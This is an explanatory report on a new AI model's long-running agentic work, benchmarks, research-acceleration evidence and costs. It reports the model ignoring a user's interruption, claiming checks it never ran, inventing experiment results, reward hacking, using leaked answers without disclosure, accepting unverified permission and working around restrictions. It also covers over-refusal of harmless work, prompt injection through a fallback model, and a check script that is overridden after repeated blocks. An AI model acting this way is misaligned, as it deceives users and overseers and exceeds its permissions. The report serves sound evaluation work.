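At extra-high effort, Klaassen interrupted one session to ask "Can you explain what you're doing?", and the model kept starting subagents without answering. Every's summary says Shipper asked the model to stop and explain, which may be a separate incident or a mix-up of names. Whether the model was told to stop matters because ignoring that order could do real damage, while ignoring a question mostly wastes time and money. The wasted money could still be substantial, since Klaassen's usage reached 1.8 billion tokens in one day.

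### The customers Anthropic quoted

Dwight Temple, a machine learning engineer at the finance company Ramp, described "one unattended 38-hour run". According to TechSpot, the model revisited an earlier conclusion and found a flaw in the labels, the correct answers attached to the data. It then ran six experiments in parallel overnight and reported a result and suggested next steps.

The account is specific, and 38 hours is longer than Klaassen's day-long sessions at Every. But some of that time must have been spent waiting for the experiments, so the model may have worked for much less. Temple did not say whether anyone had confirmed the diagnosis, what the run cost or how many similar runs had failed.

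A portfolio manager at Millennium, named only as Damien, said that the crash Fable 5.1 explained there happened about once in a million runs, that nobody on the team had explained it in four to five years, and that Fable 5 had also missed the cause. TechSpot reported that the fault was in an outside vendor's library, which may partly explain why the team had not found it.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two Fable models on the same hard problem, though Damien did not say how many attempts each model got. It is hard to confirm that a crash this rare is fixed. If the bug were still there, the next million runs would have about a 37% chance of finishing without a crash, and it would take about three million clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. The team could have confirmed the cause faster by using it to trigger the crash on purpose, but Damien did not say whether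 they did that or ran the program enough times.

Josh Boyer, an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, said the model found the root cause of "every broken build we tested" at all effort settings. A build turns source code into a finished program. Boyer did not say how many builds were tested. If there were ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and if there were 30, about 10%. Boyer's claim covers only finding the cause of a broken build, not fixing it.

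Snorkel AI's *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* reports a much worse result on related work. On tasks that involve managing builds and dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on), Fable 5.1 scored 18% and Opus 5 scored 67%. Snorkel AI attributes the low score to tasks where the right answer depends on convention and nothing fails until the final check. Both accounts could be right, because a broken build usually prints an error that the model can investigate, and Snorkel AI found that Fable 5.1 did best when tests or simulators could prove it wrong. It scored 87% on debugging, for example, though there were only four debugging tasks.

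Craig Falls, head of quantitative research at the trading firm Jane Street, said that earlier models became harder to follow the longer they worked, while Fable 5.1 "remains readable over long, multi-step tasks". Falls gave no examples, but others also found the model readable. Shipper's first message to colleagues about it was "I can actually understand what it's saying". In Every's writing tests, its text was at a seventh-grade reading level, one grade below Fable 5's.

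Fable 5.1's plainer writing is not always shorter overall. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* (2026) cites Vals AI figures in which average output on Terminal-Bench rose from 961 to 1,299 words per task, presumably compared with Fable 5, even though the sentences became shorter.

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, said that the company was moving the Opus 5 traffic in its coding agent, Devin, to Fable 5.1 on launch day. The decision carries more weight than ordinary praise because a bad choice would hurt Cognition's own product, but Yan's reasons were mainly economic. In Cognition's tests, Fable 5.1 had "matched or edged out" Fable 5 at a lower cost per task. Cheaper cache reads also made it affordable for work that Cognition had kept on Opus, starting with code review.

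That is a modest claim about ability, and it fits the results on Cognition's benchmark, FrontierCode, where the two Fable models had similar best scores. Yan gave no figures. In an interview about Fable 5 that Anthropic published, Cognition said it trusts its engineers' judgment over any score. Its most demanding developers use each new model for a day of real work and decide whether they would keep the code. CodeRabbit's results were more mixed. Its reviews had slightly better precision than with Fable 5 but were slower.

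Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI agents, was one of the few customers to give comparative scores. On its hardest test of browser agents, Fable 5.1 completed 82% of tasks, compared with 74% for Opus 5 and 57% for Fable 5. Browserbase did not state the number of tasks, and using a website is a different skill from programming. The tasks took only about ten minutes each, so the large gain over Fable 5 suggests that the improvement was not limited to very long jobs.

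### Independent developers

The best independent test of everyday web programming comes from the project behind Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for web applications. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models the same 21 tasks in an existing Rails application, three times each and at default effort settings. Hidden checks determined whether each run passed.

| Model | Runs passed | Median time per run | Cost of all 63 runs |
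|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 58 of 63 | 5.4 minutes | $75 |
| Opus 5 | 58 of 63 | 9.7 minutes | $120 |
| Fable 5 | 57 of 63 | 6.8 minutes | $146 |

Fable 5.1 tied with Opus 5 for first place and was faster and cheaper. Its one-run lead over Fable 5 may come entirely from its safeguards. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a penetration-test report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. On the other 20 tasks, Fable 5 passed 57 of 60 runs and Fable 5.1 passed at most 57.

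Kryukov and Petrov also checked whether the models knew which built-in Rails feature suited each task. A hand-written replacement can pass the checks, but it gives the project more code to maintain. Fable 5.1 mentioned the right feature unprompted in 41% of runs, compared with 35% for Fable 5 and 32% for Opus 5. It wrote its own replacement in 8 runs, Fable 5 in 12, and Opus 5 in 14. These differences could be due to chance. The tasks were also short, and both leading models got stuck on the same one, so the test provides little evidence about long-running work.

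Several developers singled out the model's ability to simplify code. Michał Wadas called it probably the first model to do this reliably, and Sean McCarthy called it the first that could significantly clean up McCarthy's codebase. This ability would be valuable in an old codebase, and most benchmarks do not measure it. The developer of spn, a package manager for C, asked the model about several large features and got back design points the developer had not considered. These are all brief personal impressions, without before-and-after code to inspect.

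Simon Willison, a programmer who asks new models to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, got his best result yet from an Anthropic model. At max effort, the drawing took almost 14 minutes and cost $3.30. The test is mostly for fun, but it shows how long the model can work on a small request at that setting.

#### Disappointed users

Latent Space quotes a commentator, who posts as kimmonismus, as not having "noticed much difference compared to Fable 5". The same person called the model "literally unusable" because of the usage limits on Anthropic's subscriptions, but another developer, who posts as theo, had used only 14% of a weekly limit. David Case reported that a single task of about two hours used 20% of a weekly allowance on one of Anthropic's largest plans. People on the same plan can therefore use up their allowance at very different rates, depending on how much work they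 let the model take on.

The safeguards also stopped some harmless work. Greg Kamradt could not finish a planned evaluation because the safeguards repeatedly rejected requests as reverse engineering. Kyle Brussell triggered the cybersecurity safeguards by using a "military campaign" as a metaphor in a session on theoretical mathematics. At Every, the model refused to log in with a test password during automated testing. Klaassen and Shipper both had fewer false alarms than with Fable 5, however.

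Other complaints were about the model doing too much. One user, Siméon, wrote that it took actions for the sake of it. Emre Barut found that it tended to write things from scratch instead of editing what was there, which uses more tokens and can make a change harder to review.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In one of the largest agent projects of 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They wrote about 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The agents used an internal research model that Anthropic calls "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", not Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the dates of the run as 7 to 17 August, two weeks before Fable 5.1's release.

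The proof is still useful evidence about the conditions in which agents of similar ability can work for days. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that records every theorem statement and how they depend on one another. The agents used this record to choose what to prove next. Before an agent began work on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

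The agents were not as good at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for one major part of the proof, but they finished it that evening.

Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so an agent quickly finds out when its reasoning has failed. Few software projects have such a strict check. Snorkel AI found that Fable 5.1 did best when something in the environment could prove it wrong, so a similar team would probably do less well on an 11-day software project where mistakes can go unnoticed. The budget was also unusual, since the run produced about six billion output tokens, which would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million.

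### Where the reports agree and conflict

Most users found Fable 5.1 easier to understand and work with than recent Claude models. Both pleased and disappointed users said it tends to do more than they asked. Klaassen liked the details it added to Proof but disliked it starting too many subagents.

Developers disagree about how many tokens Fable 5.1 uses, in large part because they compare it with different models. Every found that it used less than half as many tokens as Opus 5 at medium effort. Those who complain that it uses too many are mostly comparing it with Fable 5, often on large jobs where they let the model decide how much to do.

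Early reports disagreed about reliability. Endor Labs ran the model in Claude Code and reported that it finished every task without a timeout or failed run, which neither Fable 5 nor Opus 5 had done. Snorkel AI found that it lost more attempts outright than Opus 5. In many of these failures, the model tried to write a large file through the terminal and could not recover, usually when its work was close to correct. Claude Code has separate tools for editing files, so the harness may explain part of the difference.

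Reports also differ on how well the model checks its own work. Sualeh Asif, a director at SpaceXAI, called it "especially skilled at verifying its own work" on CursorBench. Snorkel AI describes a dependency task in which the model claimed at the end of every attempt to have rechecked five specific areas, when it had rechecked nothing. One task doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason for developers to look at the test output after an unattended run instead of relying on the model's summary.

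The most important disagreement is over whether Fable 5.1 can do work that Fable 5 could not. The Millennium crash suggests it can, at least on some very hard problems. The Rails results and most of Every's examples suggest that on ordinary programming, the improvement was mainly in speed, cost and ease of use. Both could be true, since tasks that Fable 5 already completes are a poor test of extra ability. None of these developers gave both models the same set of day-long jobs and counted how many each finished.

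## Research engineering: METR's tests and Anthropic's internal measures

The best evidence of how Fable 5.1 handles long technical work with no ready-made answer comes from research engineering, which involves building and running experiments to improve an AI system and deciding what to try next. METR tested the model on such work before release, and Anthropic measured how much it helped the company's own researchers. Both concluded that it was a strong assistant but could not replace a skilled researcher. They examined Mythos 5.1, so safeguards did not interrupt the work as they can with Fable 5.1.

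### METR's three tests

METR (2026) had access to the model and its reasoning for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR used its tests to supplement its main evidence, which was its knowledge of earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It also used a source it could not disclose. The assessment is therefore less independent than the outside trials by companies that bought access.

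The model's best result was on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is based on a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. METR's version adds constraints, presumably on computing power. An agent can change the training code, run it, see whether the time fell and try again. METR called Mythos 5.1's performance "markedly better" than that of Fable 5 and Opus 5, but thought it plausible that training had specifically prepared the models for tasks like this one.

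In Sunlight, the second test, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it. The third, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a set of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning. These two tests required the most judgement, and Mythos 5.1 was below expert level on both, although it generally did better than the public models of the time. METR's summary gives no scores for the three tests and does not describe the experts, so readers can't tell how far below them the model was.

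METR concluded that the model is especially strong on tasks with "clear, continuous success metrics" and plenty of objective feedback. If training time falls from 300 seconds to 290, for example, the agent can see that its last change helped. An agent writing a research report has no such signal and can spend days on an unimportant question without realizing it.

The same weakness had appeared in June, when METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that both models were probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". The clearest improvement METR reported in September was therefore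 in work the model was already good at.

### How METR estimates the length of task a model can do

METR is best known for its time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines that length as the time a human expert needs, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than how long the model works. Ramp's 38-hour unattended run therefore does not mean that Fable 5.1 has a 38-hour time horizon.

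METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes an average of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable time. These people don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

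p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is much shorter if we require a higher success rate. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% time horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

The estimates are rough, especially for the best models, and the choice of tasks can move a result by a factor of two in either direction. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of the older Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but leaving out tasks that anyone can find online cut it to just over seven. The horizon also fell, to nine hours, when METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. Although this change favours the model, it lowered the estimate because the fitted curve no longer had to stretch to account for failures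 on easy tasks.

METR's pre-release summary for Mythos 5.1 gives no time horizon, and METR could hardly have measured a useful one with the tasks it had that summer. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none took longer than 30 hours. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos 5 was already better than that version on METR's hardest tasks.

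On 20 November, METR published a larger update assessing public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

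### CoBench: finding the cause of real problems

CoBench, Anthropic's own test, uses problems that the company's engineers once had to solve. For example, the model might have to work out why a training run slowed down, using the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at the time. A language model then grades the answer against the cause that the engineers identified. CoBench is closer to daily work than most benchmarks because the evidence is scattered and much of it is irrelevant.

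Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than the cheaper Opus 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The system card does not report how engineers would score on problems they had not seen before.

Anthropic suspects that the loss to Opus 5 is a quirk of the test. Mythos 5.1 ran somewhat shorter investigations for the same token budget, and staff found it a little more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. That may be right, but Anthropic discounts the ranking where it conflicts with staff impressions, yet accepts the score as evidence that the model can't replace a researcher. CoBench gives developers no reason to choose Fable 5.1 over the cheaper Opus 5.

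CoBench also covers only part of research, because every problem in it has a known cause. Researchers often have to choose which problem is worth investigating, and they may never learn whether they chose correctly.

### How much the model speeds up research

Anthropic's second measure is the Anthropic ECI, its version of an index by Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scores 130.

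| Model | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the index barely distinguishes the three models. Anthropic uses it mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic saw a single jump, with Mythos Preview in April, and afterward its models improved at about the same rate as before the jump.

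Anthropic also surveys its staff. Those surveyed about Mythos Preview estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated its effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated, but expected Mythos 5.1 to help more than Mythos Preview did.

The two figures can both be right, because progress depends on more than researchers' time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, sets out a simple model of this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so four times the labour doubles the rate at which researchers find better methods (the square root of four). Companies also improve AI models by training them with more computing power,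 and extra labour does not speed this up. If better methods and more computing power each account for half of normal progress, the overall rate rises by a factor of (2 + 1) / 2, or 1.5.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared the previous model, Fable 5, with Opus 4.6. Participants were randomly assigned one of the two models and spent eight hours trying to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment is better evidence than a survey, but it was a small pilot on one task, and the goal was again a single number that the model could check.

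### Where it falls short of Anthropic's researchers

Anthropic collected cases from its own work in which Mythos 5.1 did worse than a skilled researcher would have. It published no examples or counts, only the kinds of failure:

- The model states guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them.
- It exaggerates how complete its work is.
- It fails to verify important claims.
- It ignores key instructions.
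- It keeps trying actions that are not working.

Anthropic considered these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models. It also saw fewer reckless actions, partly because it had tightened its controls on destructive commands. The most common kind that remained was the model destroying its own work.

Every and Snorkel AI saw some of the same faults, such as the model ignoring limits and claiming to have made checks it had not made. Anthropic's biology testers also found that the model builds on whatever framing a user gives it, even when the question is weak, and overlooks how errors compound over a project with many steps. They tested a version with some of its training against harmful requests removed, and Anthropic suspects this made the weaknesses somewhat worse.

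In long research projects, overstating results is probably more harmful than lacking skill, because a researcher who knows an experiment failed can at least try something else.

### Why high scores and this verdict are compatible

Anthropic had stopped using its older automated research tests to decide whether a model had crossed its threshold, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It did not run them on Mythos 5.1. A model can therefore beat people at the measurable parts of research and still be unable to do a researcher's job.

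The main reason is the difference in feedback. On a typical benchmark, someone else has chosen the goal, and the agent can test its work easily and often. METR thinks a large share of AI research happens with less feedback, which also takes more time and computing power to get. If one experiment takes a week and a large share of the company's computers, a researcher has to predict which variations are worth running instead of trying 200 and keeping the best. Even Terminal-Bench-Science leaves out open-ended work of this kind.

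Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real jobs. In earlier work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it graded their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Newer models have not closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

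Anthropic's threshold is also very high. A model meets the first condition only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model that did most of their work well would still fail if it needed a senior researcher to choose the projects and check the results.

### Was Anthropic's judgement right?

Sceptics have the stronger case on the second condition, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic wrote on 1 September that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It admitted that these measures lag behind events and that it was less confident than in earlier reports.

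Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data and produced different results. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

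Much of the disagreement is about which models to count. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one can still argue, as Anthropic did in September, that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the models Anthropic had kept internal are included. The wording of the threshold also matters. If progress doubled and AI caused three-quarters of the increase, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.75 times, which is less than a doubling. Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause.

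Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its models have crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier case, from February, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, the staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

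The case that Mythos 5.1 can replace researchers is much weaker. METR's tests support Anthropic's view that the model lacks a researcher's judgement, and models that still need direction can speed up a company's work considerably. Mythos 5.1 also does not account for all of the acceleration at Anthropic, because the period METR examined began almost a year before the model's release and Anthropic was also using unreleased models.

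## How the model behaves in long sessions

When an agent runs unattended, nobody can correct it if it strays from the task or overstates its results. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 kept to explicit limits and reported its work truthfully more often than Mythos 5 did, but it accepted unverified claims of permission more readily than Opus 5 did. Anthropic also documents several habits that waste time or produce unwanted changes, and recommends a short instruction to correct each one.

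### Habits and remedies

#### Stopping before the work is done

Anthropic writes in its prompting guide that Fable 5.1 can handle very long tasks with little guidance on how to do them, especially when the goal is clear. On complex background jobs, however, it sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step instead of doing it, or by asking permission for a step the original request already covered. Either message ends the run, so a developer who leaves the agent working overnight could find in the morning that it stopped after ten minutes.

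The remedy is to tell the model in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends it, that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, so it should take reversible steps without asking. The model should also check its last paragraph for plans, questions or promises before ending a turn, and do that work first. Anthropic says the opening statement that the user is not watching accounts for most of the effect.

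The same passage can make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request, and a wrong guess could waste a night's work. Anthropic therefore recommends adding instructions about scope, under which the model should finish everything that does not depend on the answer, then state its assumption and continue. It should stop to ask only if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless.

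#### Doing more than the task requires

When a developer asks for an open-ended feature, Fable 5.1 may also fix nearby code, extend behaviour the request did not mention, or add more test files than the change needs. Similar edits lowered its FrontierCode score, although CodeRabbit's testers thought it showed more restraint than earlier models.

Fable 5 had the same habit. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking it to look through a project's dependencies for the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. A few minutes later, it was opening browser windows on his computer, though he had not told it to use a browser.

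Anthropic's remedy is to instruct the model to report unrelated bugs in its summary and fix them only if the feature cannot work otherwise. The model can write temporary tests to check its work, but it should keep new tests only if the task asks for them or the project already has tests for that kind of change. Anthropic gave no figures, but found that this instruction led to far fewer unrequested additions and no measurable change in the success rate. This suggests that the extra work was not helping the model complete the task.

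#### Rewriting files and calling tools one at a time

Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole file to make a small change. The finished file is usually the same, but the rewrite takes longer and uses more output tokens. At ten tokens a line, changing one line of a 1,000-line file this way would take about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic recommends telling the model to use as few tokens as possible when editing and to make targeted edits when the result would be the same. With that instruction, the model did as well as Fable 5 on small and medium-sized changes.

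The model can also be slow to gather information. If a request lists several things to fetch, it usually asks for them all at once. In coding work, where the request only implies what the model needs to read, it may make one tool call per turn. Reading six files then takes six turns instead of one. According to Anthropic, this does not make the answers worse, but every extra turn takes time and uses tokens. To fix this, users can add a sentence asking the model to list what it needs next and request at once everything that does not depend on another result. Anthropic advises repeating the sentence after each set of tool results.

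Subagents can cause a similar delay if the harness makes the lead agent wait for each one. In Anthropic's coding tests, letting the lead keep working shortened the average job at similar quality and cost.

#### Giving fewer updates

Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5, especially at higher effort and during long series of tool calls. Anthropic warns that users may see nothing for minutes at a time, or get a final message that covers only the last step.

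When an agent seems too quiet, the model may have written updates that never reached the user. Its notes between tool calls arrive in a separate part of the response, which is empty by default, so developers should check that setting first. They should also delete old instructions to save all findings for the end, which some people wrote because earlier models gave too many updates. If the agent is still too quiet, Anthropic suggests asking for brief updates and a final recap that makes sense on its own. For an unattended run, the recap matters most because nobody is reading the updates.

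### What compaction can lose

When a session nears the limit of the context window, either the developer's software or Anthropic's server can compact it, and the agent continues from a summary of the earlier work. The agent can reopen files, but it loses anything that was only in the conversation and was left out of the summary.

A summary might turn an instruction not to touch the billing tables into a vague note to be careful with billing. If it leaves out a failed approach, the agent may try that approach again. A day-long run may go through several compactions, and each one could lose a detail. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction would have only a 77% chance of surviving five summaries.

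Anthropic's server already tells the model what to preserve. For developers who handle compaction themselves, Anthropic provides an instruction that asks the model to keep:

- problems that came up and how it dealt with them
- approaches that someone suggested, tried or rejected, and why
- requests, decisions and limits, stated exactly
- the current state of the work
- anything unresolved or promised
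- details that would be hard to reconstruct, such as names, numbers and exact wording

The summary should stay close to the user's own words, but it can reduce the model's explanations to their conclusions. The model can often work out its reasoning again, but it cannot recover a forgotten instruction without asking the user.

Compaction on the developer's side can also remove the model's recorded reasoning. Anthropic suggests replacing the entire history with the summary and the new request, so that the model reasons through the problem again. Editing old messages in place is riskier because Anthropic's system checks whether the text before each piece of reasoning has changed. If it has, the system may discard the reasoning or reject the request, and a rejection could halt an unattended run.

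Some developers compact the context early to save money. Anthropic advises trying later compaction with Fable 5.1, because the model's cache reads are cheap and compacting early may make its work worse. The guide gives no figure for how often the model's summaries omit something important.

### False reports and broken limits

The system card uses an automated audit to compare the models' behaviour. For each model, an AI investigator ran about 4,100 simulated sessions, playing the user and any other agents. Some sessions used real tools, including Claude Code, on isolated computers. Mythos 5 then scored the model's behaviour on several dozen measures. The table shows Anthropic's findings for Mythos 5.1.

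| Behaviour | Compared with Mythos 5 | Compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that a task is complete or verified when it is not | Less | Less |
| Misreporting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages | Less | Less |
| Ignoring explicit limits | Less | Less |
| Accepting claims of permission that it cannot verify | About the same | More |
| Acting without the human approval a step requires | Less | Slightly more |

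Anthropic warns that the audit scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models, so they are not failure rates. Mythos 5.1 could therefore make fewer false claims than its predecessors and still make too many for a developer to trust its summary. Snorkel AI's example of a model that repeatedly claimed to have rechecked its work is consistent with that possibility.

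Accepting unverified permission means treating a claim of authorisation as proof, and then doing something the model would otherwise decline. Anthropic discusses this mainly in connection with harmful requests, but it could also matter in ordinary work. For example, an agent might find a note in a project file saying the owner has approved deleting the old backups. If the agent can't confirm this, it should ask before deleting them.

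Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tested the limits of its permissions without a reason slightly less often than Opus 5. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model is too eager to finish tasks rather than seeking more control. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model, it found that the model worked around restrictions to finish a task in under 0.01% of monitored completions.

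In a prompt injection attack, an outsider tries to divert an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads. In a demanding test of coding agents, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But its safeguards redirected about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. A fallback can therefore make a session easier to hijack as well as less capable.

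The audit simulated compaction but, as Anthropic conceded, covered very long runs and teams of agents only thinly.

### Reward hacking in training

During part of its training, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Anthropic used other AI models to search these attempts for cases where Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, or gave a false account of its work.

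| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Other Claude models | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward | About 0.06% | 0.12–0.44% | Episodes in a large group of agentic coding environments |
| Attempted cheating | Roughly 20%, the lowest | Up to roughly 28% | Episodes in environments that it shared with the most recent models in the comparison |
| Final report that contradicted what the model did | 0.18% | 0.16–0.59% | Episodes in environments that it shared with the earliest models in the comparison |

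Attempts to cheat were hundreds of times more common than rewarded cheating, although the two rates may not cover exactly the same environments. Rewarded cheating matters because rewards teach the model to repeat whatever earned them. But its low rate is partly a result of Anthropic closing loopholes, so the attempt rate is a better guide to what the model tends to do. The attempt rate is also hard to interpret because, as Anthropic notes, whether an attempt is bad often depends on context.

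The 0.18% rate of false reports is probably an underestimate, because the classifier flagged only clear-cut cases. The measured rate is near the low end of the range for other recent models (0.16% to 0.30%). The largest improvement came earlier, after Opus 4.6 (0.59%) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.46%).

Anthropic had more trouble with training tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. About half of these environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. In new tests of the same kind of work, Mythos 5.1 had a reward hacking rate of around 15%. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training runs, but too late to affect this model's training.

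Anthropic also gave the model coding tasks with the solution already somewhere in the project, for example in a newer copy of the package. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all the tasks or only of those where the model found the answer. The rate was lower than Opus 5's and not significantly different from Mythos 5's. Reusing an existing fix can be sensible, but a developer who thinks the model solved the problem on its own may overestimate what it can do on a new problem.

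An early version of Mythos 5.1 gave a clearer example of a false report. In a chat where it could not run code, it wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and claimed that the second had won decisively in its "runs". Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the output indicated that the model was inventing the experiment.

### What users found

Every's experience conflicts with the audit. Every found that Fable 5.1 exceeded limits that Opus 5 respected, and in one session it kept working when a tester interrupted. The results may differ because Anthropic's measure covers limits on the model's actions, while most of Every's limits were on the length or content of its writing. The audit also covers far more cases, but in simulated scenarios. Neither result rules out the habit of adding unrequested work, because the model can do that without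 breaking an explicit limit.

Amp's *Fable 5.1* is much more favourable. Amp, which makes a coding agent, reports that the model runs for hours, takes direction well mid-task, and repairs its work when its own proof fails. One employee asked why typing felt slow in the company's iPhone app. Two hours later, the model had made a video showing the same sentence being typed in the old and new versions side by side. It had also corrected a two-pixel height difference in the comparison. A video like this is more useful than a confident summary because a developer can check it quickly. However, Amp chose the example and sells access to the model.

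In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) is sceptical of long unattended runs by coding agents in general. Gorman looked at cases where people did seem to have left the agent alone, and concluded that the work was unreliable and its owners had not noticed. Part of the evidence comes from mutation testing, in which a developer adds small faults to the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss these faults, passing them is weak evidence that the software works.

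Anthropic advises developers using Claude Code to ask for evidence, such as test output, instead of a claim of success. They can have a separate evaluator check a stated goal after every turn, or have a fresh copy of the model try to disprove the result. They can also set a script that stops the agent from finishing until a check passes. But Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks, so a finished session does not prove that the check passed.

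### Which habits remain in Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists early stopping and long silent turns among the model's habits. Fable 5.2 may end a turn with a list of remaining work or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, especially at low or medium effort. The guide no longer lists rewriting whole files, making tool calls one at a time, or adding unrequested fixes and tests, which suggests these are less of a problem, though Anthropic does not say it has fixed them.

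Some of the new entries describe too much caution. Fable 5.2 may ask for approval it does not need, or report a nearby problem without fixing it. Instructions written to restrain Fable 5.1 could make this worse, and Anthropic advises developers to review them. The guide also warns that Fable 5.2 can start more subagents than a task needs, a fault Every had already seen in Fable 5.1.

Users also still complain about overactivity. In late November, some claimed that Claude was secretly sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Breunig (2026) suggests in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that an overactive model can give that impression. The suspicion also has a history, because Anthropic originally gave Fable 5 hidden safeguards that weakened its help with AI development. Anthropic reversed that decision after researchers criticized it.

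## What long runs cost and how fast they go

Anthropic kept Fable 5's prices for input and output, $10 and $50 per million tokens, but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25. This can lower the bill for a long session by more than a third, because most of the tokens an agent uses come from rereading its own transcript. The saving depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies a lot with the effort setting and the type of job.

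### Why rereading dominates the bill

Every call includes the whole transcript so far, so the amount of rereading grows quickly. If each call adds 3,000 tokens, the tenth call carries about 27,000 tokens of old text and the hundredth about 297,000. Over 100 calls, the model rereads nearly 15 million tokens, although the transcript never exceeds 300,000.

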